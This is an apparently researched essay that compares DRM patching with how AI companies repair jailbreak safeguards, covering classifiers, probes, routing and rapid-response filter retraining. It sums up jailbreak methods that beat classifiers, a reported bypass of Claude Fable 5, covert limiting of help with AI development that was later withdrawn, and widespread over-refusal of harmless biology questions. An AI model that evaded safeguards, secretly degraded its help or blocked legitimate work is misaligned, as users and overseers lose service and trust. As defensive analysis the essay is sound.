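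US law also prohibits distributing tools for breaking copy protection, but Microsoft did not sue on that ground. The digital-rights group EFF noted the omission and thought the copyright claim might be weak. Copyright owners can use a special subpoena to make an internet provider reveal a user's identity in cases of copyright infringement, but not for breaking copy protection. McMillan and colleagues concluded that Microsoft therefore had to allege infringement, whether or not any had taken place. This motive is plausible, though Microsoft ended up taking a different route and asked the judge for permission to investigate.

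Judge John Coughenour allowed Microsoft to seek information from Yahoo and Google, the two email providers it had named. If either supplied a relevant internet address, Microsoft could ask the provider responsible for that address to identify the user. The judge gave Microsoft 120 days. EFF objected that Microsoft proposed too low a standard for exposing an anonymous person, and argued that a plaintiff should first have to present evidence for its claims.

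On 6 April 2007, Engadget's *Microsoft drops case against FairUse4WM creator Viodentia* (2007) reported that Microsoft had withdrawn its suit. TechSpot's *Microsoft withdraws lawsuit against FairUse4WM creator* quotes the notice to the court, in which Microsoft said it had been unable to find the defendants and so could not serve them with legal papers. Microsoft dismissed its claims "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again if it found them.

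Microsoft had more success in making the tool hard to find. Borland reported that Microsoft had sent "dozens" of legal letters to websites that hosted copies. AskWoody, which was sympathetic to Viodentia, wrote in 2006 that the program wasn't easy to find but that a persistent person could get it. The difficulty may have deterred some casual users. McMillan and colleagues doubted that legal action could do much more, since the program for copying DVDs was still available online after its opponents had won in court.

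### The tool of July 2007

The next public break came on Friday 13 July 2007, according to Pollstar's *Gigs & Bytes*. A forum user called Divine Tao announced a tool that defeated Microsoft's newest black boxes on both Windows XP and Vista. BetaNews cited forum users who reported that it also worked on songs for Microsoft's Zune player and films from the download service Vongo.

BetaNews noticed that "Divine Tao" is an anagram of "viodentia". But TechPowerUp's *Microsoft's Windows Media DRM Cracked Again* (2007) doubted that they were the same person, because Divine Tao claimed to have no access to FairUse4WM's source code. An anagram could be a signature or a tribute, and someone Microsoft had recently sued would have had good reason to deny writing the original, so the question remains open. If Divine Tao was someone else, identifying Viodentia would not have been enough to prevent the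 new break.

Microsoft first said its breach response team was verifying the problem, according to Infopackets' *Microsoft DRM Hacked, Again*. Jonathan Usher, who had spoken for the company in 2001 and was by then a director, later gave an interview for Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Copy Protection Cracked Again* (2007). His message had barely changed in six years, but he added that Microsoft had a full-time team to deal with such breaches.

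Usher didn't say how many songs people had stripped of their protection or when a repair would be ready. He did not expect the record labels to lose patience, but some were already trying sales without DRM. Apple had begun selling unprotected songs from EMI in May, and Amazon had announced a store that would also sell unprotected songs. Josh Bernoff, an analyst at Forrester Research, expected DRM on music to fade out within a couple of years as labels found that unprotected songs didn't hurt their sales.

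Microsoft appears to have updated the black box again on 6 September 2007, 55 days after Divine Tao's announcement. The evidence for this date is weaker than for the August and September 2006 patches, which Microsoft announced in its own emails.

### How long the breaks and repairs lasted

| Period | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool unrepaired | 19 August 2006 | 28 August 2006 | 9 days |
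| August patch undefeated | 28 August 2006 | about 2 September 2006 | about 5 days |
| Version 1.2 unrepaired | about 2 September 2006 | 19 September 2006 | about 17 days |
| September patch undefeated | 19 September 2006 | 27 September 2006 | 8 days |
| Version 1.3 unrepaired | 27 September 2006 | about 1 November 2006 | about 35 days |
| Player 11 without a widely reported break | about 1 November 2006 | 13 July 2007 | about 254 days |
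| July 2007 tool unrepaired | 13 July 2007 | probably 6 September 2007 | about 55 days |

In the first 74 days, up to the release of Player 11, Microsoft had an undefeated patch available for only about 13 days. Over the 328 days up to July 2007, it had one for about 267 days, or roughly four days in five. Nearly all the improvement comes from the long interval after November, which is the least certain entry in the table. If the reported break of Player 11 was real, at least one person had defeated that repair within about two weeks.

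Viodentia also worked faster than Microsoft in 2006, taking about 5 and 8 days to respond to patches, while Microsoft took 9, 17 and about 35 days to respond to tools. But Viodentia had to change only one program and could release it as soon as it worked. Microsoft had to supply fixes for several versions of Windows without making customers' purchases unplayable. In September it also raised the security version, a step it had skipped in August because of the delay. The finished Player 11 was a major product with its own schedule, so its release date may be a poor guide to how long the repair took to write.

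These exposure windows are also minimums, because they end when Microsoft released a repair, not when customers installed it. As far as Microsoft's emails show, Media Center users who had Update Rollup 2 and avoided test software had neither the August nor the September patch to install. On their computers, the break of 19 August was still unrepaired 39 days later, when version 1.3 came out.

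## How renewal fared in pay television, Blu-ray and PlayReady

Like Microsoft, other companies planned for their protection to be broken. Pay-television broadcasters were replacing compromised smartcards in the 1990s, and film studios later insisted on a renewable system for high-definition discs after the DVD's protection was broken and could not be renewed.

### DVDs and the permanent break

When electronics companies introduced the DVD in 1996, the studios refused to release their best films on it without copy protection, so the companies added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. People already knew that CSS was vulnerable when DVDs went on sale, according to *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020). In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, wrote a program that defeated CSS.

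CSS had no way to revoke a compromised player. The studios couldn't change the scheme without selling discs that wouldn't play on existing players, so the break was permanent. The industry turned to the courts, but a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

The studios did well from DVDs anyway, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from them. In 2001 Anderson had predicted good sales because copying was still a nuisance. Sending one film to a friend took hours even over a fast home connection. *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?* (Allen, 2007) quotes a contributor to a cryptography mailing list who also cited DVDs as evidence that a break usually has little effect on revenue. The DVD market survived the permanent break of CSS, though nobody can say how many more discs the studios would have sold if CSS had held.

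### Replaceable cards in pay television

Pay-television companies put the expensive descrambling circuits in a set-top box and the secrets in a cheap, removable smartcard. If someone broke the cards' security, the company could mail out new cards without replacing the boxes. Subscribers had little reason to refuse the new cards, since they needed a working one to watch.

Replacing every subscriber's card was expensive. Anderson writes that a new card cost several dollars per subscriber, when most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so operators didn't want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates were selling clones of each new card within months. If clones appeared after four months and the operator issued the next card after twelve, pirate cards would work for two-thirds of the time. By mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue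 to pirate cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin.

The costs also favoured the pirates. One of them, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card, whereas replacing the cards of five million subscribers at $3 each would cost $15 million.

Operators therefore looked for repairs they could broadcast, which required no action from subscribers. They bought pirate cards, studied how these differed from genuine ones, and transmitted instructions that only genuine cards would process correctly.

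A system called Eurocrypt could also revoke a single card efficiently. Suppose an operator has ten million subscribers, and pirates are using the secret key from one subscriber's card. The operator has to send a new master key to every card except that one. Operators could typically send about ten messages a second, so addressing each card separately would take more than eleven days. Eurocrypt divided the cards into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and gave each group its own key. One message could then reach the half that didn't include the compromised card, another could reach the unaffected quarter within the other half, and so on. Ten million cards need 24 divisions, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. Some extra messages replace the group keys that the pirates know, but the total is below 50, or about five seconds of transmission. The operator did have to find out which key had leaked,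 and pirates could put several subscribers' keys in one card.

Pay-television operators learned not to disable a pirate's cards at once, when few customers would notice. If they waited until the pirate had driven out competitors and built up a clientele, the failure would ruin the pirate's reputation. But a pirate left alone for too long might earn enough to become a lasting problem.

Eventually, manufacturers built secret algorithms into the card's circuits, so only a handful of laboratories could copy them. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the main commercial pirates to court. Sky brought a private prosecution against Cary, and after he absconded from an open prison, its detectives tracked him down in New Zealand. Pay television kept growing until 2008, when 75% of American households had it, and then lost ground to Netflix and other online services.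 Renewal kept the broadcasters in business during the 1990s, but driving out the main pirates required better hardware and court action.

### Revoking players on high-definition discs

HD DVD and Blu-ray, rival formats launched in 2006, both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Every licensed player held secret keys. If a player's keys leaked, the AACS authority could have new discs made so that those keys would not open them. According to an explanation in Schneier's *AACS Cracked?*, pirates couldn't avoid this by keeping a player offline, because the change came on the disc. The leaked keys would still open discs already sold.

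In February 2007 a hacker called Arnezami published a key that opened every disc released up to then. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a blog series by researchers at the university's technology policy centre, blamed the authority for using the same set of keys on all of them. It could have used different sets on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many keys, revealing more about which player they came from.

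On 16 April the authority announced that it had revoked the keys of two programs for playing discs on a PC. Their makers offered free patches. Fox News reported that Corel, which sold one of the programs, had warned customers that they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs without the patch. Owners of stand-alone players didn't have to do anything. Users of the PC programs had a stronger reason to update than users of Windows Media DRM, who could decline an update and keep playing their existing songs.

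The first discs with new keys went on sale on 22 May, 98 days after the leak. Five days earlier, SlySoft, an Antigua company that sold copying software, had updated its product to copy them. Boing Boing (2007) reported that SlySoft had apparently obtained a key from a different player. The authority had also tried to suppress the first key with legal notices, which provoked people into republishing it more than a million times.

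Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* had already suggested that attackers would extract keys from the patched programs within about three weeks, and argued that the authority would gain little from revoking keys if they worked that fast. If attackers always took three weeks and the authority always took 98 days, new discs would be secure for 21 days out of every 119, or about 18% of the time. Even discs released during those three weeks would lose their protection at the next break, because the defence described in Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) works only by altering new discs.

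Later versions of AACS had mixed results. SlySoft's customers could copy discs protected by one version five days after its release in April 2008, and discs protected by the next on the day it came out that August. For two versions released in September and October 2008, about six months passed before anyone published the keys. Those longer intervals may overstate how long AACS prevented copying, since commercial software could have copied the discs sooner without its makers publishing the keys.

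The studios' losses are harder to establish. Princeton CITP proposed judging AACS by its "marginal value of protection", meaning the studios' revenue if nobody could defeat AACS minus their revenue without its protection. By that measure, the studios lose little from a break if most people who copy a film would never have bought it. Anderson thinks other technologies did more damage to both formats: broadband replaced discs for distributing films, and cheap memory sticks replaced them for storage.

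### New protection code on each disc

Some Blu-ray discs had a second layer of protection, BD+, which could change more than the keys. It grew out of work at Cryptography Research, a small security company. Fisher (2003), in *Securing Digital Content*, described the company's idea of attaching security code to each film instead of using one scheme for all films. The player would run that code in a virtual machine, an isolated software environment, and the code would determine whether and how the film played.

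If attackers defeated the BD+ code on one disc, the studio could put different code on its next release. Customers got the update when they bought the disc, without downloading anything. But the studio couldn't change the code on discs it had already sold, and it couldn't block a popular model of player without cutting off the honest people who owned one. Attackers could also study each new version as soon as they bought a disc. In March 2008, about five months after the first BD+ discs appeared, SlySoft announced that it could copy them.

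### PlayReady since 2008

PlayReady, Microsoft's successor to Windows Media DRM, protects films on major streaming services. Like the older system, it relies on licence servers to refuse revoked devices. According to Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*, companies must update the revocation list on their servers once a week. But since version 4.3 of the server software, they have been able to ignore individual entries and keep serving a revoked device. A service might do this to avoid cutting off paying customers, because one entry can cover an entire device model.

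Microsoft also updates the software, and content owners may still refuse devices with outdated components, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Companies in between, such as those that run licence servers for others, can add to the delay. Axinom, one such company, installed a security update on 2 December 2024, 37 days after Microsoft released it, according to its change log, *PlayReady API*.

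Adam Gowdiak, a Polish security researcher, has tested PlayReady since 2022. That year he told Microsoft he could download protected films from the broadcaster Canal+ in Poland. Microsoft replied that the fault lay with the service's settings and another company's device. In 2024 he reported a different break, in Windows, that affected films from several large services. Microsoft acknowledged a problem with "a subset of content" that relied on software-based protection, and said it was working with its partners, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*. Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video.

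Gowdiak at first withheld the details because he wanted a commercial agreement, but he gave them to Microsoft for free in November 2024. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hacking Raises Questions on Vulnerability Disclosures* reported his view that some of the flaws would be fairly easy for Microsoft to fix but that the design flaws would be harder. Microsoft declined to comment. In August 2025, Gowdiak wrote that he had tested Windows 10 software from July and found that it still had the weakness, eight months after he had explained it to Microsoft. He suspected that Microsoft had given up on Windows 10, which it was due to stop supporting that October. His test doesn't show whether Microsoft fixed the weakness in Windows 11.

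PlayReady also has a stricter level, SL3000, which relies on protected hardware and is meant for the highest-quality films. In July 2025 TorrentFreak, a news site that covers file sharing, reported that certificates for this level had leaked. Microsoft asked GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, to remove them. Removal can make leaked certificates harder to find, but they still work until Microsoft revokes them. By Gowdiak's account, Microsoft took nearly two years to revoke an earlier identity that was fully compromised. He is a critic with a grievance against the company, but Microsoft has offered no public timetable of its own.

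### Anderson on patching, and the move to streaming

Anderson groups Microsoft's approach with other attempts to hide secrets in software on a machine the attacker controls. He says Microsoft kept moving the hidden code around inside Windows, so it might be in one component one month and another the next. He thinks such methods "can sometimes be made to work moderately well" if the people maintaining them are capable and motivated, but adds that very often they aren't.

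He also doubts that anyone can measure in advance how long a version will last. In the 1990s Intel paid his group at Cambridge to spend two weeks trying to break a prototype DVD player program. They got about halfway, and Intel boasted to customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later broke it after a month's work.

Anderson thinks the more dependable remedy is to keep something essential where the customer can't copy it, such as on a company's server. Much business software is now sold as a subscription service instead of a program that customers install and could copy. A film can't be protected as completely, because the picture has to reach the viewer's screen. But a streaming service can check the subscription each time someone presses play, and stop supplying films if the customer no longer pays.

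This changed what DRM had to achieve. In its FAQ, Microsoft describes a shift from protecting individual films and songs to protecting the industry's "revenue stream". A service can tolerate some copying as long as most viewers find it easier to pay. Antipiracy efforts have shifted too, especially for live sport. In *Why Streaming Antipiracy Needs to Move From Reactive to Preventive*, Scardilli (2026) reports that Maria Malinkowitsch of Verimatrix, a content-security company, advises taking down illegal streams while they are running, or at least reducing the pirates to "a chasable amount". Sterkers (2026), in *It's Time to Win Back Viewers in the Fight Against Illegal Streaming*, recommends degrading illegal streams and replacing them with messages to the viewer. Both articles appeared in the trade press, and Verimatrix has a commercial interest, but the advice suits live sport because a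 stream that fails during a match is of little use.

### When renewal worked better

Renewal worked best when one organization could make the change alone. A broadcaster could send a repair to every card within seconds, whereas the AACS authority depended on software companies to write patches, customers to install them and factories to press new discs. But central control doesn't guarantee speed. Microsoft issues PlayReady's certificates and can revoke them at any time, yet one revocation took almost two years, according to Gowdiak.

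It also helped if the protected material lost its value quickly. A broadcaster that keeps pirates out until a match ends has protected most of the match's value, even if the pirates break the system the next morning. A film on disc may sell for years, so a studio that keeps pirates out for only the first few weeks can still lose later sales.

Finally, using new keys for new content limited how much each break exposed. AACS used one set of keys on all its early discs, so a single leak exposed ten months of releases. But new keys help only if attackers can't obtain them just as easily, and SlySoft could copy the discs released in May 2007 before they reached the shops.

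## Which AI safeguards can be updated, and what an update costs

How quickly a company can repair a safeguard on a hosted model depends on where the safeguard is implemented. Trained refusals are part of the model's parameters, a classifier is usually a separate program, and the rules about who may use which model are settings on the company's servers.

### Retraining a model to refuse

To change what a model refuses, a developer has to train it further and then retest it, because the same parameters produce all its other answers. Developers therefore tend to make these changes when they release a new or revised model.

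OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the training examples for biology came from real use, AI-generated text and mixtures of the two. OpenAI concentrated on areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

OpenAI then ran jailbreak tests without its outer safeguards, so that classifiers couldn't hide a weak refusal. One test used a fixed set of attacks that AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of these attacks came from a model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the attacker could read each reply and adjust its approach over several turns. OpenAI also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds, in case the new training had reopened an old weakness.

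Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In biology, its safety score on the most dangerous requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998 out of 1. But its score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so unnecessary refusals roughly doubled, to about 2.2%. Some of the test questions came from people trying to break the model, so unnecessary refusals are probably rarer in ordinary use. Across OpenAI's wider tests, though, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

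A new model doesn't always refuse better than the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at refusing dangerous biology requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the two were about equally resistant to attackers who adapt. For that July 2026 release, OpenAI put more work into the classifiers around the model. It strengthened the refusals eight weeks later, with Astra.

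OpenAI can deploy a revised model faster than that. It updated GPT-5.6 in August while keeping the same outer safeguards, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two October updates that covered GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models. But companies update models for many reasons, and a new version doesn't necessarily repair a particular refusal.

Anthropic had another reason to look beyond refusal training. In early experiments, it trained a model against jailbreaks that had worked, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A developer could retrain and retest a model and still have fixed only the attacks it had seen.

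### Turning written rules into classifiers

Anthropic calls its list of what to allow and what to block a "constitution". In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted topics include common medications and high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The company turns the list into working classifiers as follows:

1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests on every topic in the list, both permitted and forbidden, and then writes answers to them. Another model removes any requests that turn out to be refusals.
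2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds a collection of ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn what most users ask.
4. It trains one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers.
5. It chooses the score at which each classifier will block.

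After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

This process lets Anthropic repair the classifiers in several ways. The simplest is to lower a threshold, which needs no training but blocks more harmless requests. If the classifiers miss a topic or style of attack, Anthropic can add the topic to the list or the style to the variations, generate new examples and retrain. The main model doesn't change, so Anthropic doesn't have to retest abilities such as coding and translation. Anthropic wrote that it could adapt its classifiers quickly during development because it didn't have to collect examples by hand.

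An even more flexible design would give a general-purpose model written instructions for spotting harmful requests. The company could then update the safeguard by editing a paragraph. Anthropic tried three versions of this design, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests. They also needed less compute, so Anthropic accepted slower updates.

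### What the 2025 classifiers cost

Anthropic's best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems. The 183 participants who failed to find a universal jailbreak were attacking one of them, a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. That refusal rate was too high to be practical for a commercial chatbot.

Even the prototype leaked some harmful information. Nine of the 113 reports from testers contained substantial answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions. One report seemed at first to answer all ten. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had signaled a stop. Fixing such an error requires correcting the server's code, because the server could have kept sending tokens after a better classifier's stop signal too.

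The later system, which Anthropic tested on machine-generated attacks, was practical enough for general use. It needed 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase was about 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance.

However, this system covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same improved methods to the prototype's broader list, which also included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The 1.74% is a total and the 0.38 points is an increase, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the higher figure suggests that honest users have more requests refused as a company adds subjects to the list. People asking about chemistry were also affected more than the average suggests.

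The public challenge in February 2025 drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total to the four who got through all the questions. It judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The company planned to use the results to improve the next version.

### The January 2026 replacement

Further testing found two kinds of attack that could defeat the old design, whose classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Some attacks scattered harmful material through a longer exchange, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

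These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. When Anthropic tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Anthropic did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that weakened the model less.

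Anthropic could not have fixed the whole problem by retraining on more examples, because an output classifier that never receives the question can't use it to interpret the answer. Engineers had to change the design, as with a weakness in Microsoft's master copy of the black box.

The first of three changes replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the whole exchange. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair.

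To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic then built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

Finally, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal state:

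p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are numbers the model has already calculated while processing a token. The probe multiplies each by a weight it learned in training, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability. It averages its readings over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

The probe takes little extra compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already done. In Anthropic's example, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

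When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without letting it block anyone. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

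The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Compute (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
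| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. The final system refuses about a third less than that rebuilt version, and slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

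The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks, because the final system's result depends on a single discovery. If that system were exactly as weak as the old design, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance (assuming discoveries are independent). Anthropic also changed the conditions between rounds by replacing half the test questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and protecting different Claude models.

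Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing the final system. That is encouraging, but the cascade without a probe also passed its official test, and expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The probe also makes the safeguard more dependent on the model, because it reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state. Another model will represent the same conversation with different numbers, so Anthropic will probably need a new probe each time it changes the main model. Training a probe takes little compute, but Anthropic still has to test it. In an appendix, Anthropic warns that automated tests alone can make a safeguard look good on a limited set of cases, and recommends regular testing by people.

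Almost a year passed between the public challenge and the paper on the replacement, much longer than Microsoft took to respond to FairUse4WM. However, Anthropic could retrain and adjust classifiers in the meantime, and the year included work on cost as well as security.

### Routing rules and account limits

Some safeguards are easier to change because they consist of instructions or settings. OpenAI gives its models written rules about when to ask the user to confirm a risky action on a computer before taking it. It trained the models to follow such rules and sends the current text with each task. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists the ability to update the rules quickly as one advantage of this approach.

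A company can also apply different limits to different accounts. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which covers many requests that could help either a defender or an attacker. OpenAI can switch this boundary on for an account it considers high-risk without further training. In biology, Astra scored 0.977 for safety when OpenAI tested it against this stricter policy.

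A company can set looser limits for people it has vetted. The Next Web reported that in OpenAI's test of advanced hacking tasks, such as getting around a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with restricted access, completed 95%. A security researcher's usefulness to an employer could depend far more on access to such a version than on a small improvement in a classifier.

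Account limits work only as well as the company judges its users. An attacker can take over a trusted account or divide a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI includes both possibilities in its threat model and has given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users.

Routing sends a request to a different model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. Because they would also block honest users, OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A false alarm then does less harm, since the user may still get an answer, and a company can make its classifiers more cautious.

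### Claude Fable 5 since June 2026

Anthropic relied heavily on routing when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects, and sent the ones they flagged to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of trusted partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may still get only harmless help, because the dangerous requests lie further in. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

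Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model, so up to 5% did. That is much higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the January classifiers flagged, although a session can contain many requests and a switch is milder than a refusal. The article calls the cybersecurity and biology filters "quite sensitive".

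The wide margin also made independent testing harder. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that several organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

The first change to the safeguards took about two days. Anthropic had disclosed in its system card that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give them less effective help with developing advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and promised that, starting that week, users would see when the system moved such a request to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’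 AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The change was meant to restore users' trust, and no attacker had prompted it.

The next change came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

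Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine programming and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Programmers therefore faced more interruptions so that Fable 5 would block something other models would do anyway.

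The 19 days are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic can replace a classifier, because the company was also waiting for the government to lift its restrictions and had no users to protect in the meantime. Like BSkyB in 2006, it had ended the exposure by withdrawing the product, which left its paying customers without it.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks need the fastest response. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could obtain it. For the most severe cases, such as an attack in progress on a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme and says it is working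 with other companies on a common rating system.

In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, this time to let more through. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions, including many from people who wanted help understanding a lab result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden topics, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests and those with both peaceful and harmful uses. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional researchers in fields such as virology still had to use the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

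Biology users had waited 58 days for this. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The broad filter thus let it release Fable 5 earlier but gave biologists worse service.

The update didn't reach everyone at once, even though the model ran on servers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates it to 6 August for the company's own products. The same page, which includes information from September, listed the update as still to come for the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic may have been slow to revise the page, but a model hosted on several companies' platforms may get the same update on different dates.

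Later models needed different rules again. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 sends some of these questions to Opus 5. A more capable model can therefore require new routing even if nobody has found a jailbreak.

Anthropic charges for a request even if a biology classifier blocks it before the model has written anything. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, in which attackers send large numbers of requests to see what gets through. But a customer who pays by usage and asks a harmless question about a virus may have to pay for the refusal, and again for an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't charge when a cybersecurity classifier blocks a request at the same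 stage, because false alarms are more common there.

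## Turning a few observed jailbreaks into a new filter

When someone finds a new way past a classifier, the company may have only one or two examples from which to train a better one. Rapid response is a way of making those few examples go further. It is the closest AI counterpart to a DRM patch, and it works as a loop:

1. The company notices a successful jailbreak.
2. An AI model writes many variants of it, keeping the general approach but changing the harmful request.
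3. The company retrains its filter on the variants, mixed with harmless requests.
4. It checks that the new filter doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.
5. It puts the new filter into service and watches for the next break.

A filter trained on a single jailbreak that asks about a particular poison might learn to block the poison's name, and miss the same approach when someone uses it to ask about explosives. Training the filter on hundreds of variants about different subjects helps it learn the approach instead, because that is the main thing they have in common. The harmless requests in the training data keep the filter from treating every long or oddly worded message as an attack.

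### The 2024 experiment

The idea comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS. They were about as pessimistic about preventing breaks as Microsoft's inventors had been. People had publicly broken some of the best defences for AI models within hours of release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress. So the researchers measured how well a defence could recover after a break.

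The researchers chose six families of attack and ran each one against 100 harmful requests to get training examples. They used another 100 requests to test the updated defence against the same kind of attack, and a further 100 to test it against an altered version. No request appeared in more than one set.

The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In front of each stood the same filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which checked requests before the model saw them. For each family of attack, another AI model made 1,000 attempts at writing variants. Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using the results:

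| Method | What the defender changes | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the filter | The filter's parameters | Best against both the original and the altered attacks |
| Text-matching rules | A list of patterns to block, which an AI model writes and refines | Strong against the original attacks, much weaker against altered ones |
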